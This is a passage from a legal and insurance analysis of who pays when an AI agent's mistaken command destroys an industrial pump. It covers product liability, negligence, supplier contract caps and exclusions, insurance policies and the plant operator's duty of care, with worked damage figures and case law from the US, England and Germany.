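The leading case is *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Companies that had chartered oil tankers sued the maker of the ships' turbines after parts broke up and damaged the turbines. They sought repair costs and income lost while the ships were out of service. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in negligence or strict liability "to prevent a product from injuring itself".

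The Court reasoned that when a product destroys itself, the buyer has simply not received what it paid for. A business can negotiate a warranty or buy insurance against that loss. Tort liability for every customer's lost profits could also leave a manufacturer with enormous and unpredictable debts.

The tanker companies had an argument that would also appeal to the pump's owner, because some courts had allowed claims when a product destroyed itself suddenly and dangerously rather than wearing out. In *Pennsylvania Glass Sand v. Caterpillar* (1981), for example, a federal appeals court let a company sue after a fire damaged its front-end loader. The Supreme Court considered this distinction too uncertain for businesses to plan around. It also declined to treat the turbines' parts as separate products, since the manufacturer had supplied each turbine as a single unit and almost every machine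 consists of components.

*East River* was a maritime case, so it doesn't bind state courts in ordinary disputes, but most states follow the same basic rule. Under that rule, the plant operator can't recover the 180,000 euros for the pump from its manufacturer in tort.

The motor and pipework are different because of the "other property" exception. In *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J.M. Martinac & Co.* (1997), a defective hydraulic system caused a fire that sank a fishing boat. The boat's first owner had added a skiff, a net and spare parts before selling it to the claimant. The Supreme Court held that the product itself was what the manufacturer had sold to the first user, so the additions were other property and the claimant could recover for them.

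The plant's claim could therefore depend on how the equipment was purchased. If the plant operator bought a bare pump and added the motor and pipework, those are other property. If the manufacturer sold all three as one package, the motor and pipework are part of the same product as the pump, and the operator cannot recover the 70,000 euros either.

The plant operator could instead argue that the agent was the defective product. The agent's supplier sold software, so in a claim against that supplier the pump, motor and pipework should all count as other property, even though the pump would be the product itself in a claim that the pump was defective.

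Not every court would accept this. In *Sea-Land Service v. General Electric* (1998), a replacement connecting rod failed and damaged a ship's engine, and a federal appeals court treated the rod and the engine as one integrated product. A defendant could argue that an agent and the control system it runs are also one product. The comparison is fairly weak, because a connecting rod is useless outside an engine, whereas an agent may control dozens of machines from different makers.

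Some states go further and bar tort claims between businesses even for other property, if the parties could have foreseen the damage when they made their contract. Michigan's Supreme Court did so in *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), where farmers said defective milking systems had harmed their cows. An integrator selling an agent to run pumps can easily foresee that a bad command might break one.

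The plant operator must also persuade a court that the agent is a product. The American Law Institute's influential restatement of product liability law (1998) defines a product as tangible personal property, and includes other things that are distributed and used in a similar enough way. Courts have reached different results on software. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm New Jersey used to assess the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product, partly because it was not distributed commercially. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case brought after a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

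An industrial agent looks more like a product than either of these. A company sells it, and the complaint concerns what it did to a machine, not the ideas in its text. But the integrator may have sold mainly engineering work, and strict product liability generally doesn't apply to services. The plant operator has a better strict liability claim if it bought a standard agent than if it hired engineers to build one.

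### Suing for negligence instead

Where there is no strict liability, the plant operator has to prove fault. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that under English law, if nobody was at fault, the loss generally stays with whoever suffered it. However, negligence law protects business property as well as private property.

English law draws its main line between physical damage and pure economic loss. The classic example is *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), which happened to involve a furnace. Contractors carelessly cut a power cable that belonged to the electricity board, and a steelworks lost power for over 14 hours. The steelworks had to remove the metal in its furnace before it solidified. It claimed for three losses:

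| Loss | Amount | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the metal in the furnace | £368 | Yes |
| Profit lost on that metal | £400 | Yes |
| Profit lost on four more melts during the power cut | £1,767 | No |

The lost profit on the damaged metal resulted from physical damage to the claimant's property. The other four melts never started because there was no electricity, so the lost profit on them was purely economic loss. Lord Denning openly based this distinction on policy, reasoning that power cuts are a common hazard, that businesses can insure or install backup supplies, and that there might otherwise be no end to the claims. Edmund Davies LJ dissented because he saw no good reason to treat the lost profits differently when both were a foreseeable and direct result of the same carelessness.

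In the pump case, production stopped because the plant operator's own equipment broke, so the 900,000 euros look more like the £400 than the £1,767. The result would be different if the agent had tripped the plant without breaking anything. Most of the failures simulated by Vyas and Mercangöz and by Alhazmi were trips without damage, and an English plant operator would usually have no negligence claim for them.

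The facts of *Muirhead v Industrial Tank Specialities* (1986) are even closer to the pump example. A fish merchant planned to buy lobsters cheaply in summer, keep them in a tank and sell them at Christmas. The electric motors on the tank's pumps kept cutting out because they weren't suited to the British voltage, and lobsters died. The company that had supplied the system was insolvent, so the merchant sued the maker of the motors, although they had no contract with each other. The Court of Appeal allowed compensation for the dead lobsters and the financial loss that followed from their deaths, but not for the cost of the unsuitable pumps or the wider lost profits of the failed business.

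The House of Lords confirmed in *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991) that damage to a defective thing itself is normally pure economic loss. An English plant operator could therefore claim against the pump's manufacturer for the motor and pipework, but not for the pump. It could claim against a careless integrator for all three, because the integrator damaged property it hadn't supplied.

A claim against the model developer would be harder. According to SCL, the UKJT considers that developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed when harm comes from unforeseeable or poorly tested uses. A company that trained a general chatbot and had never heard of the plant would be well placed to dispute that it owed a duty, unlike one that marketed its model for process control.

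German law gives more protection to the owner of a machine that destroys itself. In the float-switch case of 1976, a company bought an industrial cleaning and degreasing unit with electric heating elements. A float switch was supposed to cut the power when the liquid ran low, but it failed, the elements overheated and the unit caught fire. The time limit for a contract claim had passed, so the buyer sued in tort.

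The BGH allowed the tort claim because the defect was at first confined to the switch, a small, separable part, and the rest of the unit was sound when the buyer received it. When the switch failed, it damaged property the buyer already owned. German lawyers call this *Weiterfresserschaden*, roughly "damage that eats its way onward". Under later cases, the buyer has only a contract claim if the damage is the same as the loss of value that the defect caused from the start.

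*East River* and the float-switch case are hard to reconcile because in both, a faulty part ruined the machine around it. The Supreme Court compared what the buyer received with what it had bargained for, while the BGH asked whether the buyer had owned something sound that the defect later destroyed. The American rule is easier to apply because German courts have to decide how separable a part is, and nearly every machine has separable parts.

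If the pump had come with a low-flow switch that failed, the float-switch case would help a German plant operator claim for the pump itself. But the pump had no such switch, and it is harder to argue that a missing switch is a defective part that damaged an otherwise sound machine. The claim against the integrator is simpler because the plant operator already owned a working pump when the agent's command destroyed it. Section 823 of the German Civil Code protects property against negligent damage, and compensation includes the resulting lost profit.

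Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) says it is unsettled whether German fault-based claims can be brought alongside claims under the new directive. For a plant's equipment, there seems to be little doubt that they can, because Article 2 preserves claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, and the recitals give fault as an example.

### What the plant operator could recover

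The lost production is the largest item and the hardest to divide. Suppose the plant was down for nine days at 100,000 euros a day. A new pump could have been running after six days, but the pipework took all nine to repair. The first six days would have been lost even if the pipework had survived, so in a claim against the pump's manufacturer they follow from damage to the pump itself. Only the last three days, or 300,000 euros, clearly follow from damage to other property. Under the English rules, the plant operator could expect at most about 370,000 euros from the manufacturer, including the motor and pipework.

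The table assumes that the plant operator is a company, that it bought the pump separately from the motor and pipework, and that the integrator supplied the agent later. "Yes" means the law allows compensation for that kind of loss if the plant operator proves that a defect or fault caused it. A contract may still limit the claim, and the plant operator's carelessness may reduce it.

| Claim | Pump (€180,000) | Motor and pipework (€70,000) | Lost production (€900,000) |
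|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive, against anyone | No | No | No |
| UK 1987 Act, against anyone | No | No | No |
| French strict liability, against the pump maker | No | Yes, if the existing rule survives | Possibly the part caused by motor and pipework damage |
| US strict liability, against the pump maker | No | Yes in most states | Only the part caused by motor and pipework damage |
| US strict liability, against the agent's supplier | Yes, if the agent is a product separate from the pump | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
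| English negligence, against the pump maker | No | Yes | Only the part caused by motor and pipework damage |
| English negligence, against the integrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German negligence, against the pump maker | Only if a separable faulty part destroyed the rest | Yes | The part caused by recoverable damage |
| German negligence, against the integrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The plant operator has a strong financial reason to blame the agent rather than the pump. In England or Germany, a successful claim against the integrator could cover the full 1.15 million euros, about three times the 370,000 euros the operator could recover from the pump maker in the example. The claim against the integrator is also more plausible, because the pump worked as designed.

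## How do contracts and insurance divide the loss?

Most suppliers' contracts would cut the plant operator's negligence claim against the integrator far below the full 1.15 million euros. Businesses can largely decide between themselves who bears a loss, and a clause can limit claims for negligence as well as breach of contract. In the US, the economic loss rule also leaves many disputes over damaged equipment to contract law. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of the UKJT statement, reports that the taskforce expects contract to be the main basis for dividing AI losses within a supply chain.

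The plant operator has one contract with the integrator and probably another with the pump's manufacturer, while the integrator has a contract with the model developer. The terms of these contracts often don't match, so a company with two of these contracts can be left with a loss that it can't pass on under either.

### What the supplier promised

A warranty is a promise about what the supplier is selling, and the law adds some warranties that the contract doesn't state. Under the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods in nearly every US state, a seller that knows the buyer's particular purpose and knows the buyer is relying on its expertise promises that the goods are fit for that purpose. The UK's Sale of Goods Act 1979 has a similar rule. But a hosted agent may not count as goods, and a company that sells engineering work in England usually promises only to use reasonable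 care and skill.

German law can be more generous to customers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 2006 that supplying software over a network for a fee is mainly a rental, which makes the supplier liable, even without fault, for defects that existed when the parties made the contract. Suppliers commonly exclude this liability in their standard terms, and German courts generally let them.

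Model developers promise very little about results. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its service "as is" and disclaims fitness for a particular purpose. OpenAI promised in its May 2025 agreement for business customers that its services would conform "in all material respects with the Documentation". A correctly formatted tool call setting the pump to 90 percent probably meets that promise.

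Industrial suppliers also limit what they promise. In its *Universal Customer Agreement* (2024), Siemens promises that software will work substantially as documented, but not that it will be error-free or "fail-safe". Siemens issued a new version in April 2026 (*Universal Customer Agreement (UCA)*, 2026). The company's *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) require the customer to review AI output for accuracy and suitability before relying on it.

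That condition suits a report or a draft program but fits badly with an agent that writes directly to a PLC, because nobody reads the output before the motor speeds up. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, address agents explicitly: "You are responsible for actions they take". They also require the customer to provide oversight suited to the possible consequences. The clause covers OpenAI's own agents and "related agentic features", so it may not cover an agent that an integrator builds on the bare model. However, the May 2025 agreement already made customers responsible for how they used the output.

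A plant operator would be better protected by a specific promise from its integrator than by a general promise of reasonable skill. The integrator could promise, for example, that the agent won't raise the pump's speed unless an up-to-date reading shows that the discharge valve is open. The command in the pump case would clearly break that promise. If the integrator had promised only reasonable skill, it could argue that it connected every signal the plant operator had asked for.

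### Exclusions and caps

Suppliers protect themselves in two further ways: they exclude certain kinds of loss altogether, and they cap what they pay for the rest.

| Supplier's terms | Lost production or profit | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Excludes indirect losses, "including" lost profits and production | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Excludes indirect losses, "including" lost profits | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
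| Siemens Austria, June 2025 | Excludes loss of production outright | Price paid in the contract year for subscriptions, or the price of the order for other products |

OpenAI's cap and exclusion don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A newer version of its business terms took effect in January 2026. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the document-tracking website ConductAtlas, shows the same 12-month limit.

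If a contract excludes indirect and consequential loss, "including" lost profits, the word "including" may limit the exclusion to lost profits that are indirect. English courts have traditionally treated "indirect or consequential loss" as loss that arises only from special circumstances, so profit that a plant would naturally lose when its pump broke is direct loss. In *Pegler v Wang* (2000), the supplier had used this kind of exclusion, and the court held that the customer could still claim its direct lost profits. Later English judges have questioned the traditional reading, and other countries' courts may not follow it. Siemens' *Base Terms Austria* (2025) avoid the problem by listing loss of production as a separate item, for which Siemens "will never be liable" even if it was foreseeable.

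Suppose the pump's integrator charges 60,000 euros a year, excludes lost production in the same clear way, and caps its liability at one year's fees. What it pays is the smaller of the cap and the loss that remains after the exclusion:

payment = min(cap, total loss − excluded loss) = min(60,000, 1,150,000 − 900,000) = 60,000 euros

The plant operator carries the other 1,090,000 euros before insurance, or about 95 percent of the loss, even if it proves that the integrator was careless. Changing one clause may not help much:

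| Terms agreed with the integrator | Integrator pays | Plant operator carries before insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Lost production excluded, cap of €60,000 | €60,000 | €1,090,000 |
| Lost production included, cap of €60,000 | €60,000 | €1,090,000 |
| Lost production excluded, cap of €500,000 | €250,000 | €900,000 |
| Lost production included, cap of €500,000 | €500,000 | €650,000 |
| Uncapped indemnity for damage to the plant's property only | €250,000 | €900,000 |
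| Uncapped indemnity that also covers the resulting lost production | €1,150,000 | €0 |

To recover more than 250,000 euros, the plant operator has to negotiate both the cap and the exclusion. Removing only the exclusion doesn't help because the cap still limits recovery to 60,000 euros, and raising only the cap helps up to 250,000 euros. The price will probably rise if both change, since an integrator earning 60,000 euros a year can't sensibly risk a million on one pump.

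The integrator also has to consider what it can recover from its own suppliers. If it accepts liability for lost production under the 500,000-euro cap and pays a model developer 40,000 euros a year, it could owe the plant 500,000 euros and recover at most 40,000 from the developer, and only if the developer was at fault. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle".

### Indemnities and restricted uses

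An indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss, often even if nobody was careless. *AI poses new challenge for product liability* (2026), by the insurer Zurich, advises risk managers to pay close attention to indemnities in AI supply contracts. The model developers Anthropic and OpenAI indemnify customers only against third parties' intellectual property claims, so their indemnities don't cover broken machinery.

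The indemnities that customers give can matter more. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement required customers to indemnify it against third-party claims related to applications they had built, and the liability cap didn't apply to this indemnity. Suppose the plant operator, which has no contract with the model developer and so isn't bound by a cap, sues the developer in negligence. If the claim succeeds, the developer could recover the damages from the integrator that built the agent, which might then pay far more than the 60,000 euros it had agreed with the plant. The indemnity that customers give Anthropic is narrower and covers third-party claims related to their inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules. An integrator that left the valve's state out of the prompt might still face an argument that the claim relates to its inputs.

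An integrator can reduce this risk by extending its liability cap to its suppliers. In Siemens's Austrian terms, for example, the limits also apply to licensors and subcontractors. English law generally lets a third party rely on a clause that expressly benefits it, so with similar wording a model developer could rely on a cap in a contract it did not sign.

Some suppliers also restrict risky uses. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in certain sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. A pump at a waterworks would be more likely to fall under that rule than one at a paint factory. A customer that broke OpenAI's policies also lost its protection against claims for indirect loss. An integrator that passes such a restriction on to the plant gains a strong defence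 if the plant operator later turns off human approval.

### When a court will set a clause aside

American courts usually enforce liability limits that two businesses have agreed to. Section 2-719 of the UCC allows a seller to exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. An exclusion is presumed unconscionable when consumer goods injure someone, but not when the loss is commercial.

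The same section helps a buyer whose only agreed remedy "fails of its essential purpose". If the contract entitles the plant operator only to corrected software, the operator could argue that this remedy is useless once the pump has been destroyed. But courts disagree about whether a failed remedy also cancels a separate exclusion of consequential loss. In *Chatlos Systems v National Cash Register* (1980), the supplier never got a computer system working properly. A federal appeals court held that the repair remedy had failed but still enforced the exclusion. A monetary cap is harder to challenge on this ground, because the supplier can always pay it.

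New York courts don't enforce contractual liability limits against gross negligence, and California's Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury. Neither rule helps the equipment's owner much if the integrator merely overlooked a maintenance valve.

In the UK, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a business to show that a clause limiting its liability for negligent property damage is reasonable. The same test applies to many limits in a supplier's written standard terms. The court looks at what the parties knew or should have known when they made the contract. If the clause caps liability, the court also considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

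Two software cases show that courts enforce some liability caps and reject others. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low and lost about 1.3 million pounds. The courts refused to enforce a cap of 100,000 pounds, partly because the supplier had 50 million pounds of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap of about 105,000 pounds against a claim of some 5.5 million, because experienced companies of similar strength had negotiated the contract. To challenge a cap, the pump's owner would try to show that its position was like the council's, for example because the integrator had ample insurance and would not negotiate its terms.

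German law is the strictest on standard terms, even between businesses. A supplier can't use them to exclude liability for gross negligence or for carelessly breaching an essential duty, though it may limit liability for the careless breach to the foreseeable damage typical of such a contract. A broken pump and a stopped plant are foreseeable results of a bad pump command, so that limit may not reduce the integrator's liability much.

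If a clause limits liability more than the law allows, a German court strikes it out entirely rather than trimming it to the legal maximum. A plain cap of 60,000 euros with no exceptions could therefore leave the integrator liable for all 1.15 million. The cap would stand if the parties had truly negotiated it, but courts want evidence that the supplier was willing to change the clause. Siemens' separate terms for Germany, *Solutions Supplemental Terms (AGB Germany)*, exclude intent and gross negligence from the limit on liability for late delivery.

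The governing law named in the contract partly determines whether any of these controls applies. Siemens chose Swiss law and arbitration in Zurich for its European companies in the 2024 agreement. Swiss law also voids advance exclusions of liability for gross negligence, but Swiss courts review standard terms between businesses much less strictly than German courts do. Anthropic applies Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and sends disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. A British company that accepts such terms generally can't rely on the UK reasonableness test.

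### Which policy responds

The plant operator can insure against much of the loss that its contracts leave with it. It needs first-party insurance, which covers its own losses. The suppliers need liability insurance, which covers what they owe to others.

| Policy | Who usually buys it | How it applies to the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery breakdown | Plant operator | The most likely source of payment for the pump and motor |
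| Property | Plant operator | Covers fire, explosion and similar events, but often excludes mechanical breakdown |
| Business interruption | Plant operator | Covers lost profit if the damage that stopped production is itself insured |
| Cyber | Plant operator | Often limited to attacks, data and system outages, with no cover for broken machinery |
| General and product liability | Integrator or manufacturer | Covers damage to somebody else's property, but not the supplier's own defective product |
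| Professional indemnity, or errors and omissions | Integrator | Covers careless design or advice, but some policies exclude physical damage |

Which insurance policy pays can depend on why the agent sent the command. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?*, Hinton (2026) interviewed Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream monitors connected vehicles and is expanding into robots. Levy pointed out that an attack, faulty software and a bad configuration can all cause the same damage, but the responsible party and the relevant policy may differ in each case. Levy has a commercial interest in this distinction because he sells the monitoring that would identify the cause, but the distinction also matters for the pump. Its agent was misconfigured, so machinery breakdown cover is more likely to pay than a policy against hackers.

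German insurers' model terms for machinery breakdown cover sudden, unforeseen damage, with examples such as operating errors, a lack of water and the failure of control devices. An agent's command doesn't clearly match any of these examples, since a machine operated the pump and the control system worked as designed. But the list isn't exhaustive, so unforeseen damage should still be covered. Ordinary wear is a standard exclusion, so it would be much harder to claim for a bearing that an agent wore out over several months.

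Business interruption cover normally requires physical damage, so if an agent shuts down the plant without breaking anything, the operator may have no claim under its property or machinery policy.

The operator should also tell its insurer about the agent. UK law requires a business to present its risks fairly before it buys or renews a policy. In Germany, a policyholder must not substantially increase the risk during the policy without the insurer's consent, and an insurer could argue that giving an AI agent control of the pumps did that. The insurer could reduce or refuse payment, depending on how blameworthy the operator was.

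### Exclusions for cyber and AI losses

Property policies used to be vague about losses caused by computers. Hinton reports that since 2020 the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required first-party property policies to make clear whether they cover cyber losses.

The wording of the exclusion can decide the pump claim. An older London market clause, CL380, excludes losses from using a computer "as a means for inflicting harm". Nobody meant to harm the pump, so that clause shouldn't apply. Newer model clauses also exclude losses from a "cyber incident", which includes an error in operating a computer system, even without an attacker. An insurer could argue that the agent's command was such an error.

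One of these newer clauses, LMA 5401, has no exception for physical damage. Another, LMA 5400, restores cover for a fire or explosion that results from a non-malicious incident. If the boiling water burst the pump's casing, the parties might argue about whether that was an explosion. If a bearing seized without causing a fire or explosion, LMA 5400 wouldn't restore cover. A plant operator can avoid the argument by asking its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers damage from a mistaken command by an AI agent.

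Many policies still neither include nor exclude AI risk explicitly, which insurers call "silent AI". Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, cites a report that classes more than 90 percent of insurers' AI exposure as silent. This can favour the plant operator, since a policy that covers sudden damage from any cause it doesn't exclude should cover damage from an AI agent.

Anat Lior, a law professor interviewed by Douglas, expects insurers to cover AI under existing policies and doubts that they will start with broad exclusions, as they did with cyber risk. Some insurers have already moved toward exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the US market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. One excludes injury and property damage arising from generative AI, another excludes only personal and advertising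 injury such as defamation, and a third applies to product liability policies.

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses such as text or code. A language model that produces a tool call seems to fit this definition, but a conventional optimiser that calculates a pump speed might not, even if it causes the same damage.

These exclusions affect liability policies, so they don't remove the plant operator's own machinery cover. They can still hurt the operator by leaving its integrator uninsured. A generous indemnity from a small, uninsured company is worth little, and many liability policies also exclude contractual obligations that go beyond what the law would impose. The operator should check that the integrator's insurer has agreed to cover an indemnity of 1.15 million euros before relying on it.

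### Insurance for AI performance

A few insurers sell cover for AI that performs badly. Munich Re has offered aiSure since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy with Lloyd's insurers in 2025. Such cover typically depends on first testing the model and agreeing a level of performance. The insurer pays for specified losses if performance later falls below that level.

Insurance that pays out when a model's average accuracy drops suits a chatbot better than an agent controlling a pump, because one wrong command can be enough to destroy a machine. For example, the GPT-5 models that Hofmann and colleagues tested would not have triggered a policy that pays out when accuracy falls below 95 percent. A plant needs cover for single events. It should also check whether the policy counts a command as an error if the model was never told that a valve was shut, because the model may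 have performed exactly as it did in testing.

### When the insurer pursues the supplier

An insurer that has paid a claim can usually take over the policyholder's right to sue (called subrogation) whoever caused the loss. A dispute may therefore continue long after the plant has its money.

Suppose the plant operator's machinery policy covers the pump, motor and pipework with a deductible of 25,000 euros, and its business interruption cover starts after three days. The insurer pays 225,000 euros for the physical damage and 600,000 euros for six of the nine lost days in the earlier example, a total of 825,000 euros. The plant operator bears the remaining loss of 325,000 euros.

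The insurer now pursues the integrator, but it gets no better rights than the plant operator had. The exclusion and the cap still apply, so the most it can recover is 60,000 euros. Countries differ on who keeps that money:

| | Plant operator's final loss | Insurer's final loss | Integrator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, if the policy doesn't change the usual order | €325,000 | €765,000 | €60,000 |
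| Germany | €300,000 | €790,000 | €60,000 |

In English law, the insurer recovers its payment before the policyholder gets its deductible back, as the House of Lords held in *Napier v Hunter* (1993). German law gives the policyholder priority for the same type of loss, so the operator first recovers its 25,000-euro deductible for the physical damage and the insurer takes the remaining 35,000 euros. Many US states also put the policyholder first, but their rules vary and insurance policies can change them.

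A plant operator can unintentionally damage its insurer's right to recover a payout from the supplier. Some contracts waive this right, known as subrogation. Many US property policies allow a waiver signed before the loss, but a policyholder that releases its supplier afterwards risks losing its cover. Claims can also expire. Siemens's Austrian terms, for example, exclude them two years after the event.

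The insurer might prefer to sue the model developer, because the plant operator never agreed to a liability cap with that company. It would need to show that the developer owed the plant a duty of care, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. If the plant operator's own staff had connected the agent, the insurer couldn't sue the integrator, because the integrator would be its policyholder, and an insurer can't use its policyholder's rights to sue the policyholder.

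## What care does the plant operator owe?

If the plant operator or its insurer sues the integrator over the pump, the integrator will probably reply that the operator was careless too. The operator's staff shut the discharge valve, left the pump able to run and let an agent control its speed. In most legal systems this carelessness could reduce the damages. Carelessness can cost the operator even more when its agent wrecks another company's equipment, because that company can sue for the loss.

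### When the operator is the claimant

Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, English courts reduce a careless claimant's damages by whatever share they consider fair. German courts do much the same under section 254 of the Civil Code. American rules differ by state. California reduces damages in proportion to the claimant's fault. Texas does too, but gives nothing to a claimant who is more than half to blame, and Maryland generally gives nothing to a claimant who is to blame at all. For an uncapped negligence claim over the whole 1.15 million euros, assuming the court allows one, the results would be:

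| Operator's share of the blame | England, Germany or California | Texas | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1,035,000 | €1,035,000 | €0 |
| 40% | €690,000 | €690,000 | €0 |
| 60% | €460,000 | €0 | €0 |

A low liability cap can make the operator's carelessness almost irrelevant in England, because courts there apply the reduction first and the cap afterwards. If f is the operator's share of the blame, then:

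payment = min(cap, (1 − f) × (total loss − excluded loss))

Suppose the contract excludes lost production and caps liability at 60,000 euros, as in the earlier example. An operator that is 40 percent to blame has a claim for 60 percent of 250,000 euros, or 150,000 euros, so it still receives the full 60,000. It would receive less only if it were more than 76 percent to blame. The operator's carelessness matters far more if it negotiated a high cap, or if its insurer sues a model developer that has no contract with the plant.

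Whether the operator's own carelessness reduces its damages also depends on the type of duty the integrator broke. In *Barclays Bank v Fairclough Building* (1995), contractors contaminated a bank's premises with asbestos while cleaning the roofs. The Court of Appeal refused to reduce the damages for the bank's own carelessness, because the contractors had broken a contractual duty that didn't depend on reasonable care. So if the integrator had promised that the agent would never speed up the pump without a current valve reading, an English operator could probably claim without any reduction, up to the cap. If the integrator had promised only reasonable skill, a court could reduce the damages. German courts can reduce them in both cases.

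### When the operator is the defendant

Suppose the pump's casing bursts and wrecks a compressor. If the compressor belongs to the factory next door, its owner can sue the plant operator for negligence, and there is no contract between them to limit the claim. If the accident only cuts off steam that the neighbour buys from the plant, the loss is purely economic, and the neighbour will usually need a contract claim to recover it.

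If the operator had hired the compressor, its owner would be in a stronger position than the neighbour. In English law, a company that holds someone else's goods generally has to prove that it took reasonable care of them, whereas the neighbour would have to prove that the operator failed to take reasonable care. The same rule may help a customer that leaves its moulds or materials at the plant. Hire contracts often go further and make the hirer pay for any damage.

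An operator that pays one of these claims can try to recover a share from the integrator, but the liability cap in their contract may leave the operator paying most of the claim.

### How much care is reasonable?

The best-known test comes from an American case about an unattended barge. In *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the owner's bargeman was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

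B < P × L

The barge's owner was a claimant, like the pump's owner, and the court reduced its damages for the sinking because nobody had been on board the barge. English courts weigh similar factors without a formula.

Suppose a position sensor for the discharge valve and an interlock would have cost 4,000 euros. They would be worth buying if they reduced the chance of this 1.15-million-euro accident by more than about 0.35 percentage points (4,000 ÷ 1,150,000) over their working life. Nobody has good figures on how often agents wreck pumps, but the threshold is so low that a court might not need them. AIChE was already warning in 2013 about starting pumps remotely without checking them.

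The operator couldn't defend itself by showing that other plants also run agents without such sensors. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tug owners liable for sending out tugs without working radios, although few owners supplied radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

### Precautions before connecting the agent

A careful operator would start with a hazard analysis. Process plants commonly use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team asks what would happen in each section of the plant if there were no flow, too much flow, reverse flow and so on. For the pump's discharge line, the team would soon identify a closed valve as the cause of "no flow" and an overheated pump as the result. The team would then ask, for every variable the agent can change, which hazards a bad value could trigger.

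CISA and its partners advise operators to consider first whether an established technology would meet their needs. This advice could be awkward for an operator in court, because in Alhazmi's simulations conventional advanced control kept the plant within limits as reliably as the best agent did.

The operator should also give the agent only the access it needs. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. The pump's agent needed write access to only a few setpoints, within fixed ranges, and only when nobody was working on the equipment.

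If a hand-operated valve has no sensor, the maintenance paperwork can show that it is shut. Plants often issue a permit before maintenance, and the integrator could link the permit system to the agent's credential so that the agent cannot access the pump while the permit is open.

As a simpler precaution, the operator could have isolated the pump from its power supply while the valve was shut, so that no command could have started it. This may be the integrator's best argument against the operator, because a court could accept it without deciding anything new about AI.

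### Precautions once the agent is running

A hosted model can change without anyone at the plant touching it. The operator therefore needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of changes, and a set of test commands to repeat after each update. One command should be to raise the pump speed while the valve is shut. CISA recommends testing on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. It also tells operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI.

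Staff must be able to take over when the AI fails. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills they need to do this. The agency suggests teaching them to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. A control-room worker who noticed that the pump was running fast but drawing little power might have stopped it in the few minutes available.

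The logs should record what the agent received and what it sent. CISA also wants the logs to identify the agent separately from machines and human users. Otherwise its commands might appear under the name of the worker who was logged in.

CISA's guidance is voluntary and covers critical infrastructure, so a paint factory's operator could argue that it wasn't the intended reader. A court could still use the guidance as evidence of what a careful operator should have known by December 2025. Nine agencies from seven countries issued it, and companies including BP and Cisco contributed. But the guidance is better evidence that the dangers were known than that any particular precaution was standard practice. The agencies note that current international AI standards broadly concern IT systems, not industrial control.

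### Rules written to protect workers

The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009) sets minimum safety requirements for work equipment, which member states put into national law. Employers must provide suitable equipment, train the workers who use it and warn them about foreseeable abnormal situations. They must also have a competent person carry out a special inspection after modification work or other exceptional events that could make the equipment unsafe. Connecting an AI agent to a pump could count as modification work.

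One of the technical requirements is that a significant change in speed or pressure must result from deliberate action on a control provided for the purpose. Without its two exceptions, this requirement would appear to rule out AI control altogether. The first exception covers changes that expose no worker to a hazard, and it could apply if the pump room was empty. The second covers changes that are part of an automatic device's normal operating cycle. It suits a machine that repeats a fixed sequence better than an agent that makes a new decision each time, although the operator could argue that adjusting the speed is the agent's normal operation.

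The same annex requires control systems to allow for the failures expected in use, and equipment to have a clearly identifiable means of isolating it from all its energy sources. The UK's Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 contain similar rules on controls, inspection and isolation. Since a 2013 change in the law, even an injured worker in Great Britain generally can't sue for a breach of these regulations alone and has to prove negligence.

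In the US, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 1992) introduced a process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, to protect employees from accidents involving highly hazardous chemicals. It covers only processes that hold enough of these chemicals, so it would not normally apply to a plant pumping water. The rule requires written procedures for "management of change", which covers changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the US employment law firm Fisher Phillips, says the practice has become more important outside refineries and chemical plants too.

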